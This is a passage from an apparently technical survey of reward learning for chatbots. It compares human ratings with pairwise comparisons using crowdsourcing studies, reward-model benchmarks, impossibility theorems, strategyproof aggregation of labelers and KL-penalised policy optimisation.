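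The theorem gives ratings and comparisons the same bias, but not the same noise. One can think of a BTL comparison as a person forming an impression of each answer, equal to its reward plus a random error, and choosing the answer with the better impression. For the BTL formula to hold, that error must have a standard deviation of 1.28. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this is larger than the entire range, and a perfect answer beats a worthless one only 73% of the time. The noise in ratings can be arbitrarily small.

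In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reversed order. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. If the errors were normally distributed, the standard deviation of a single rating's error was 5% to 7% of the scale's width. Some people may have remembered their first rating, which would make the true noise larger. With noise of the measured size, the corrected theorem implies that learning from comparisons takes 190 to 460 times as many records as learning from ratings, which is hard to believe when the same people are judging the same answers.

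A fairer test gives both tasks the same noise. Suppose that a person's impression of each answer has a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. Asked for a rating, she reports the impression, and asked for a comparison, she names the answer with the better impression. A comparison then preserves only the sign of the difference between two impressions. When the gap is small, the sign is worth $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the difference itself. A hundred comparisons are worth about 64 pairs of ratings, or 127 single ratings, so

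$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}=\frac4\pi\approx1.27$$

for any $\sigma$. With many answers compared in all possible pairs, the ratio falls to 0.64. Under equal noise, then, neither format needs more than about 1.6 times as many judgements as the other, although each comparison requires reading two answers. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

We can't tell from the success of systems trained on comparisons which format is less noisy, because nobody knows how well the same systems would have done with ratings. But an experiment can test the equal-noise model. If people compare two items by rating both in their heads, sorting items by one group's ratings should produce as many errors as another group's direct comparisons.

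### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran this experiment on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform for *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Each of seven tasks went to 100 people, who either gave numbers or chose which of two items had the larger number. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted ties as half an error.

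| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of ten advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in eight paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of ten people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances for sixteen pairs of cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
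| Frequencies of ten piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of twenty image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in every task. The table is good evidence that ratings and comparisons fluctuate in different ways, and it supports Ji and colleagues' belief that people compare with less noise than they rate. The argument that ratings contain strictly more information, because a learner can always sort them, assumes that both kinds of judgement fluctuate in the same way, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* points out.

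The support is weakest for the two tasks most like judging a chatbot. Taglines and search results have no correct score, so "error" for these tasks means how often people disagreed with each other. For taglines, the formats differ by two percentage points. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), a reanalysis of what appear to be the same experiments, lists 305 direct and 195 converted comparisons of taglines. With so few answers, the standard error of the difference is about four points by a rough calculation.

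The saving in time also looks different per judgement. The answer counts imply that each person made five comparisons of the ten taglines, while people in the other group gave ten ratings. One comparison therefore took about 50 seconds and one rating about 34. For search results the figures are 10.5 and 9.3 seconds. People finished the comparison version sooner because it asked for half as many answers. (Comparisons of cities were faster even per answer, at about 10 seconds against 19, if the sixteen items made eight pairs.)

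A comparison doesn't record how much better one option is than another, so when a learner pools many judgements, the low noise in each comparison has to make up for that missing information. Shah and colleagues tested this on the three tasks that had a known truth and suitable data. They repeatedly drew five people from each group, fitted a statistical model to each group's answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. They then measured the squared error and the rank correlation with the truth, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 on average for a random one.

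| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons produced a better ordering in all three tasks, and an ordering is what a learner needs if it only has to pick the best answer. Ratings had a lower squared error on spelling, but the gap of 0.008 is too small to count as a real difference, since results varied between draws with a standard deviation of at least 0.12.

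Part of the advantage may come from how Shah and colleagues combined the ratings. Their model assumes normal noise, so its estimate is a plain average. People who guess a distance in miles or a frequency in hertz can be wrong by a large multiple, and one such guess among five can make the average badly wrong. A median might have done better, for the same reason that the median of means helps with extreme scores.

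Shah and colleagues also prove bounds on the squared error under the Thurstone model, which resembles BTL but uses normal noise. The bounds for ratings and comparisons shrink at the same rate as the number of judgements grows, so which format is better depends on the noise levels, not the size of the dataset. But the bounds are too loose to show at which noise levels the two formats are equally accurate, because even in the most favourable case, the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of 400,000.

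### Judging answers side by side

When people compare answers instead of rating them, they see two at once and choose between them rather than giving a number. Most experiments change both of these things together.

Ji and colleagues cite several studies for the accuracy of comparisons, including a 2018 paper by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser on a method called RankME. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes its use in a competition between 20 text-generation systems and a baseline. Crowd workers saw five systems' outputs for the same input and judged each one against a reference sentence and against the other outputs. The organisers report that the method makes ratings significantly more consistent than other ways of collecting them. But workers still give numerical ratings under RankME, so its success is a reason to show people several answers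 together, which developers can do without giving up ratings.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran a similar test on chatbot answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated language model. In their main experiment, 13 people rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item. They combined three people's judgements into one label, then checked whether the two ratings in a pair implied the same result as the comparison.

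They did so for only 40.6% of pairs. The paper presents this as a serious inconsistency between the formats, but most of the disagreement involves ties:

| Result for the pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% |

Where both formats gave a winner, they contradicted each other about a third of the time. The baseline for judging this is how often people disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).

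So the ratings predicted the comparisons about as well as one more person's comparisons did. Neither figure is impressive, since random labels in the same proportions would score about 56%. Combined labels from three people should agree somewhat better than a single person's label, so the format could have a modest effect. But ordinary noise in the ratings and comparisons could explain most of the inconsistency.

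Bansal and colleagues also had people rate both answers in a pair side by side. When they converted these ratings into winners and ties, 58% of the results differed from those of the separate ratings. Separate ratings and comparisons disagreed at nearly the same rate, 59.4%, so asking for a choice instead of a number can't be the main source of the disagreement.

### Do comparisons contain less bias?

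The same experiment gives some evidence on the bias towards long answers, which made ratings of the salt answer misleading earlier. If people have this bias and comparisons reduce it, length should affect ratings more than comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found no effect of length in either format. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get higher ratings.

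They do suggest that people weigh qualities differently when rating answers than when comparing them, but they offer weak evidence for this, because they illustrate it with a single pair of answers and describe that pair in two opposite ways. In the abstract, people rate the denser answer higher but choose the more accurate one when comparing. In the body, people favour an answer for its density when comparing and penalise it for its density when rating.

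In a larger dataset, ratings and comparisons both favoured the second answer by about five percentage points. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The second answer was rated higher in 39.3% of cases and the first in 33.9%. In the comparisons, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Annotators may prefer whatever comes last, or stronger models may have written the second answer more often.

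A person's leniency cancels when she compares two answers, as it does when she rates both and the learner uses only the difference. Theorem 5 leaves out this advantage because it applies one bias function to all judgements.

### Training reward models on both kinds of label

In Wang and colleagues' data, the strength of preference correlates with the difference in helpfulness ratings at 0.90, much closer agreement than any in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. This is at least partly because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting and made the comparison just after writing down their ratings, so they had good reason to be consistent.

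Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons make finer distinctions. But their procedure could produce such a figure from guessing alone. Annotators had no option for "equally good", and the final label was the rounded mean of the three most similar judgements. If every annotator chose at random which answer to call "slightly better", three annotators would produce a preference 25% of the time, four would produce one 62.5% of the time, and five would always produce one, because at least three of the five must agree.

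Agreement between annotators doesn't show whether comparisons are better than ratings either. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.878 for comparisons and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings. But the kappa for comparisons was 0.489 before they kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs with a wide spread or no clear winner.

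A better test is how well a reward model learns from each kind of label. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must score the better of two answers higher.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength of preference | 92.7 |
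| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Such a score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so ratings and comparisons with strength performed equally well. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that the training method has to use all the information in the label. Comparisons that record only the winner, which the BTL guarantees assume, came last. On tasks that require telling a great answer from a merely good one, they scored 80.3, against 84.2 for ratings. One would expect the opposite if winner-only comparisons were especially good at capturing fine distinctions.

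The benchmark consists of comparisons, so it is unlikely to have favoured ratings. Training on both kinds of label gave the best result of the four, though the gain over ratings alone was about the size of the uncertainty. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also derived comparisons from the ratings and found these less useful for training than comparisons people made directly, which fits the results from Mechanical Turk.

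Ratings are clearly better than comparisons for one practical task, discarding every answer below a chosen standard, because a model trained on ratings predicts scores on the original scale from 0 to 4. The scores of the best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and were meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Bansal and colleagues trained reward models as well, with labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges then set the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model:

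| How people judged the result | Gain in win rate, trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the second row shows no detectable difference. The first row does favour comparisons, but the comparison reward model was trained on 46,500 labels and the rating reward model on only 24,600. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test, using the same prompts and answers for both formats.

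These experiments date from 2014 to 2024, and better chatbots may have changed how ratings perform relative to comparisons. About 80% of Alpaca-7B's answers already received more than 4 points out of 7, and many received a perfect score. As answers improve, more of them will share the top rating, but raters can still pick the better of two such answers by comparing them. Developers could also add higher grades to the rating form.

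More recent studies that used only one format can't settle the question, because reliability depends so much on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. In the 2026 study of response similarity, the correlation between raters was 0.45 for similarity of meaning and 0.69 for similarity of form. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that three people gave identical comparison labels to 70 of 100 items, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.77. Compared with those labels, ratings look far more reliable in the first study and possibly less reliable in the second.

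Shah and colleagues recommend that developers collect a few judgements in both formats, on items whose true values they know, before choosing one. This is difficult for chatbot answers, because few have a known true value. Developers could instead have a separate panel judge a small set of answers very thoroughly, then check which format lets a handful of ordinary raters reproduce the panel's ranking in the same working time.

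## Many raters who disagree, where comparisons have impossibility results too

The guarantees for comparisons assume that all raters share one reward function. Suppose instead that two groups of raters value answers A and B differently, and the developers want the answer with the higher average value.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 49% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

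Average ratings favour B. If every rater compares the answers without error, A wins 51% of the comparisons. With BTL noise, members of the first group pick A 52% of the time and members of the second group 31%, so A wins only 42% overall. A learner who fits one BTL model to these results puts B ahead by 0.32, close to the true 0.34. With noise, the results depend on how strongly raters prefer an answer, because raters who hardly care choose almost at random and their votes nearly cancel.

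This works only while the differences in value are small. If all the values were about 40 times as large, A would win a majority again. On the 0-to-4 scale of the carpet example, suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 4. B is better by 0.4 points on average, but A wins 54% of the comparisons. Raters who prefer an option by 2 points already choose it 88% of the time, and those who prefer it by 4 points choose it 98% of the time, so doubling the strength of a preference changes few choices. A learner who knows which rater made each comparison could estimate each rater's rewards separately and average them, but would need many comparisons from each rater.

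### When nobody records the strength

With error-free comparisons, even that is impossible. In a second world, the 51% value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, while the 49% value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. A is now better on average, by 0.70 to 0.35, but each rater makes the same choice as before. Any rule loses at least 0.17 on average in one of the two worlds.

Better coverage would not help, since every comparison already includes both the best answer and the only alternative. Pessimistic MLE subtracts a penalty for sampling error, which vanishes as comparisons accumulate, and then picks A. A more cautious learner could consider all values between 0 and 1 that fit the raters' choices. A might then be up to 0.49 worse than B, and B up to 0.51 worse than A. This learner picks whichever answer is the baseline, so the baseline determines the choice, as it did for the bleach answers.

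Comparing more answers can change the winner without supplying the missing information. Add a third answer, C, that the 51% rank last and the 49% rank between B and A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the BTL fit ranks the answers by their total wins, a voting rule called the Borda count, and B comes first. Replace C with an answer that the 51% rank between A and B and the 49% rank last, and A comes first. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. (The papers discussed below do not contain these examples.)

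### Two impossibility theorems

The same difficulty arises with a single set of preferences when a model has to trade one prompt against another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer with consistent preferences over whole language models. They prove that no algorithm selects the most preferred model for every feasible set of models and every possible preference, however many error-free comparisons of answers it receives.

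The proof uses two feasible models. One might answer a medical question better, and the other a question about style. Two developers can agree on which answer to each question is better but disagree on which question matters more. Their comparisons are then identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

The theorem depends on the set of models being restricted. If a policy can give the best answer to every prompt, as in the table of carpet and capital questions, it doesn't have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. Real models have limited capacity, and training usually keeps them close to an earlier model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a training run on comparisons. For 27% of the examples, the loss was higher at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

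Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify how much worse a model trained on comparisons can be. They represent a pretrained model as a fixed set of $m$ strategies and a rule that assigns queries to them. Further training changes only the rule, and there are far more possible queries than the model can tell apart. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that for every pretrained model and training algorithm, there is a utility function on which unlimited, error-free comparisons leave the trained model worse than the best achievable one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt m$. This holds even if the utilities of the $m$ strategies add up to 1 on every query.

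A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and must use the same one for all queries. The queries form ten equal groups, each with its own favourite strategy. In one group, the favourite is worth 1 and every other strategy is worth 0. In the other nine, all strategies are worth almost exactly 0.01. The best strategy has an average utility of 0.109, but a learner cannot tell from the comparisons which group has the strong preference. In the worst case, it can do no better than pick one of the ten favourites at random, which gives an average utility of 0.019, lower by a factor of 5.7.

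The ratio looks more alarming than the difference, which is 0.09. In this construction the best achievable utility falls like $1/\sqrt m$, so the suboptimality shrinks as the number of strategies grows. The two-answer example has a smaller ratio but a larger suboptimality.

Noise does not always help the learner either. Theorem 3.4 uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a strategy with utility $u_i$ beats one with utility $u_j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, and the factor rises to order $m$. Utilities of 0.01 and 0.02 then produce the same win rate as 0.5 and 1, so the learner cannot tell which queries matter. In the usual version, which exponentiates the utilities, the learner misses only an additive constant for each query, which is harmless. Zhao and colleagues object that developers cannot verify which version describes their raters.

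They expect the damage to be greatest for cautious strategies that are seldom the best on a single query but rarely fail, such as backtracking to check a solution. To test this, they generated pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The test is one-sided because backtracking helps mainly when the direct answer would have been wrong, and using only correct answers excludes those cases.

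The remedy may require little extra information from raters. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that reduces the factor from order $\sqrt m$ to a constant using only on the order of $\log^2 m$ numerical scores. Raters could, for example, flag especially poor answers or state how large some of their preferences are.

### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers to state the strength of their preferences in money. A labeler sees two answers and says how much they would pay for the better one. The learner fits differences in reward to these amounts by least squares and then maximises the average reward. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that this selects the most preferred feasible model once the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers. The proof treats the stated amounts as exact and assumes that an extra dollar always has the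 same value to the labeler.

They collected amounts from five labelers on more than 25,000 pairs of answers, but nobody paid these amounts. The labelers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted amounts for new pairs with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on choices. This comparison favored the first model, since choices contain no information about the unit.

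Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the BTL model, because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This is weak evidence, because BTL is an assumption about repeated choices between the same two answers and does not restrict how strength of preference varies between pairs.

The most direct test used pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge each model as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the labeler sided with the method using amounts in 32 of these, sided with DPO in 4, and was indifferent in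 12. This is good evidence that amounts contain information that choices lack, though the same people supplied the amounts and the final verdicts.

The gains were smaller when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on the real labels:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
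| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on amounts traded some accuracy on style for more accuracy on differences that people valued highly. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but the increase is two percentage points from a very low base.

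### Whether two people's ratings share a scale

Adding up different people's ratings assumes that a difference of 0.8 means the same to each of them. In the opening example, the 49% may use the whole scale for mild preferences, while the 51% fit strong ones into a tenth of it. A could then be the better answer, even with the same ratings. Information is again missing, this time about how strong a preference each rating difference represents, and this weakens the case for ratings whenever raters disagree. A rater's leniency cancels out when the same person scores both answers, but a rater who spreads scores more widely still gets more influence.

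Developers could rescale each person's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With only two answers, the rescaled ratings show only which one each person prefers, so A leads by 51 to 49. With more answers, the result depends on which other answers people rated.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves a preference unchanged. This holds for a single preference, and they do assume that all the labelers report on the developer's preference. But when raters have different preferences, dividing each person's amounts by a different number can change which answer has the higher average.

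Suppose the 51% have mild preferences on every question, with typical differences of 0.1, while the 49% have typical differences of 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two groups' preferences equally strong, and A wins. If the groups instead have similar typical differences on other questions, B wins. The method in effect assumes that everyone cares equally about chatbot answers overall. That may be a reasonable rule of fairness, but we cannot tell from the ratings whether it is true. Measuring preferences in money does not solve this, because a dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

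BTL comparisons also depend on a shared scale, because the learner measures each rater's strength of preference against that rater's own noise. If the 51% answered eight times as consistently as the model assumes, A would win 50.4% of the comparisons, even though nobody's values had changed.

### Raters who misreport

Once the strength of preferences counts, raters have a reason to exaggerate it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study $k$ labelers who each want the final policy to suit their own rewards in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They call an algorithm strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain, on average, by answering comparisons according to false rewards.

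Existing methods fail this test. In one example, action $a$ is worth 0.5 to each of two labelers, while action $b$ is worth 0.75 to the first and 0 to the second. A method that maximises average reward picks $a$. But if the first labeler answers as though she dislikes a feature of $a$ that she doesn't actually care about, $a$ seems to be worth 0 to her. The method then picks $b$, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

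Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that one strategic labeler can cause a loss of almost $BL$, the largest possible reward, where $B$ and $L$ limit the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. But their proof uses the sum of welfare over labelers, although they define welfare as the average. With $k$ labelers, the average loss in their example is about $BL/k$, or 1% of the largest possible reward when $k = 100$. The policy in the example still loses nearly all the value it could have had.

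A short calculation, not in the paper, bounds the harm in general. With unlimited data and honest answers from everyone else, one false report changes the apparent total value of any policy by at most $2BL$. The chosen policy's total is therefore at most $4BL$ below the best, or $4BL/k$ per labeler.

Ruling out manipulation altogether leads to much greater suboptimality. Under Theorem 3.5, every strategyproof algorithm has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least $(k-1)/k$ for rewards of at most 1, regardless of coverage or the number of comparisons. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always follow the same voter's preferences. That voter may slightly prefer an action that is worthless to everyone else over one that everyone likes. For randomised algorithms, the proof uses a later theorem,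 under which a strategyproof rule can also be a random mixture of such dictatorships and votes between two fixed options.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median of MLEs, extends pessimistic MLE to several labelers:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights and draw a confidence ellipsoid around them.
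2. Pick one weight vector from each ellipsoid and take the median of the $k$ weights for every feature. Do this for all possible picks.
3. Score each policy by its lowest value over all the resulting medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The median limits the effect of one labeler's exaggeration, just as it limits the effect of one extreme rating in the median of means.

For honest labelers with $n$ comparisons each, and $d$ features, the paper bounds the suboptimality, up to constants and logarithms, by

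$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\,\sqrt{\frac dn}\cdot\max_i\kappa_i^\star,$$

where $\kappa_i^\star$ measures how well labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the best policy. A labeler's possible gain from lying shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, but this part of the guarantee requires coverage of every policy, since a lie might lead to any of them. The policies must also be able to adjust each feature independently of the others. Randomised choices among the four bleach and water answers satisfy this condition. A table with a separate feature for each of several actions does not, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely.

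Because of the factor $k$, halving the bound takes four times as many labelers, each making 64 times as many comparisons, or 256 times as many in total. The factor remains even when all labelers have identical rewards, so hiring more people who agree worsens the guarantee. It looks avoidable, since the median of the labelers' weights for a feature can't be off by more than the largest error in any one of those weights. A bound based on this would need coverage of each feature separately, as the box-shaped confidence sets of Li, Ma and Srebro do.

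The first term has a more serious problem, because its proof assumes that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as $k$ grows, which is false for skewed distributions. In the opening example, let one feature mark answer A, so that 51% of raters give it a weight of 0.1 and 49% a weight of −0.8. The mean is −0.34 and the median is 0.1. With enough raters and comparisons, the algorithm picks A and its loss stays at 0.34. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as weights distributed symmetrically around their mean.

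With unlimited data, the algorithm's choice depends only on the sign of each median, which amounts to a majority vote on every feature. Labelers cannot gain by exaggerating because the choice no longer depends on the strength of their preferences, which is also the information that error-free comparisons lack.

### Errors that do not shrink

Honest raters can also be persistently wrong. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses online learning, where the learner tries a new policy in each of $K$ episodes. After each episode, $M$ sources, such as people or automated judges, compare the outcome with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the new outcome may differ from an ideal judge's by a total of at most $\omega$ over all episodes. The regret is the total shortfall from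 the best policy in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the outcome to the reference.

For every algorithm, Shi and colleagues prove that there is a problem with expected regret of at least order

$$\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\},$$

up to logarithms and never more than $K$. More sources reduce the first term by averaging out random noise. They do nothing for the second.

The proof of the second term uses two actions. One beats the reference with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and the other with probability $1/2$, where $\Delta=\omega/K$ (capped at 1/4). All the sources answer at random, so each is wrong by at most $\Delta$ per episode and stays within the budget. Their answers carry no information about which action is better. If each action is equally likely to be the better one, the learner picks the wrong one half the time and has an expected regret of $K\Delta/2$.

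With $K=10{,}000$ episodes and an average error of 5 percentage points, $\omega=500$. The regret is then at least 250 in one of the two cases, or 0.025 per episode, whether there is one source or a hundred. If the average error stays at 5 points as $K$ grows, this lower bound per episode stays at 0.025. The same two problems give the bound for every $K$, so the failure occurs on fixed problems. The loss per episode can vanish in every case only if $\omega$ grows more slowly than $K$.

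The two terms are equal when the average error is $1/\sqrt{KM}$. At 10,000 episodes, that is 1 percentage point with one source but 0.1 with a hundred. Adding sources therefore helps only if they are very accurate, at least in the worst case. In the proof, all the sources err in the same direction. The budget counts each source's errors separately, so errors that cancel between sources still count in full.

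Lasting disagreement among raters also counts as error in this model, because the model assumes a single ideal judge. In the opening example, a judge who applied BTL to the average values would choose A 42% of the time. A rater who always chooses A deviates from this by 58 percentage points every time, and a rater who always chooses B deviates by 42, so $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$.

Shi and colleagues nearly match the lower bound with an algorithm that gives less weight to comparisons the learner is still uncertain about. For linear rewards and a known environment, its regret is of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, multiplied by the number of features. A standard optimistic method that pools all the answers as if they were unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$. The algorithm's guarantee requires an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance and no longer holds if the true value is higher.

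The upper bound does not apply to a fixed dataset, because it relies on choosing new policies. The two-action argument still applies, because the random answers would be uninformative for any choice of episodes. An offline learner with any number of such comparisons therefore has an expected loss of at least $\Delta/2$ in one of the two cases.

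## Staying close to a reference policy, and whether explicit pessimism is then needed

Every guarantee so far has judged a policy mainly by its true reward. Developers who train language models usually optimise something slightly different. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

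$$J_\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A small $\eta$ keeps the learned policy close to the reference. As $\eta$ grows, the penalty vanishes and only the reward counts. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/\eta$.)

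Whether this penalty is a good substitute for pessimism, as Zhu and colleagues suggested, depends mostly on $\eta$.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, define

$$\pi_\eta(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=\frac1\eta\big[\log\frac{\pi_\eta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\log Z\big]$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

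$$J_\eta(\pi)=\frac{\log Z}{\eta}-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi_\eta$ is the best policy. Any other policy falls short of it by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\eta)/\eta$, which is the penalised loss.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ lies between 1 and $e^{\eta R}$, so the ratio $\pi_\eta(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is at most $e^{\eta R}$. The same bound holds for a policy computed from estimated rewards, if the estimates stay in that range. The penalty therefore ensures coverage by itself when the data come from the reference policy. For $R=1$, the ratio is at most about 2.7 when $\eta=1$, but it can reach about 22,000 when $\eta=10$.

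A strong penalty also keeps the policy close to a bad starting point. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer, worth 1, only 1% of the time and an answer worth 0 otherwise. With $\eta=1$, the best policy under the penalty gives the excellent answer 2.7% of the time, even if the learner knows the rewards exactly. With a weaker penalty, $\eta=10$, it does so 99.6% of the time.

### Plain and pessimistic estimates on the carpet data

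In the earlier carpet dataset, blotting has 990 ratings and a true mean of 0.6, while each of ten home remedies has one rating and a true mean of 0.3. Suppose the reference policy gives these answers in proportion to their number of ratings. Suppose also that blotting's ratings average exactly 0.6 and that three of the ten remedies receive a thumbs-up, which is the expected number.

One learner puts the plain averages into the formula for $\pi_\eta$, and another puts in the LCB scores with their Hoeffding penalties. The results below come from a direct calculation, not from any of the papers.

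| $\eta$ | Share of remedies, plain | True reward lost, plain | Penalised loss, plain | Penalised loss, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.0025 | 0.0011 | 0.0046 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.0067 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.000001 |

At $\eta=1$ the plain estimates do better. The pessimistic learner almost drops the remedies, whereas the best policy under the penalty keeps them at 0.7%. At $\eta=20$ the plain learner recommends barely tested remedies nine times out of ten, and the greedy rule's original failure is back. (The penalised loss can exceed the loss in true reward because it includes the cost of moving away from the reference.)

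### Why the loss can shrink like 1/n

Let $e(a)$ be the error in the estimated reward of answer $a$. When the errors are small, expanding the KL divergence gives

$$\text{penalised loss}\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\eta}\big(e(a)\big).$$

Errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so their variance shrinks like $1/n$. With 1,000 thumbs ratings split evenly between two answers, the penalised loss at $\eta=1$ is at most about 0.000125. On the same data, the greedy rule without a penalty has an expected loss of 0.0054 in true reward at the least favourable gap between the answers. With a hundred times as much data, the bound on the penalised loss falls by a factor of 100 and the greedy rule's worst-case loss falls by a factor of 10.

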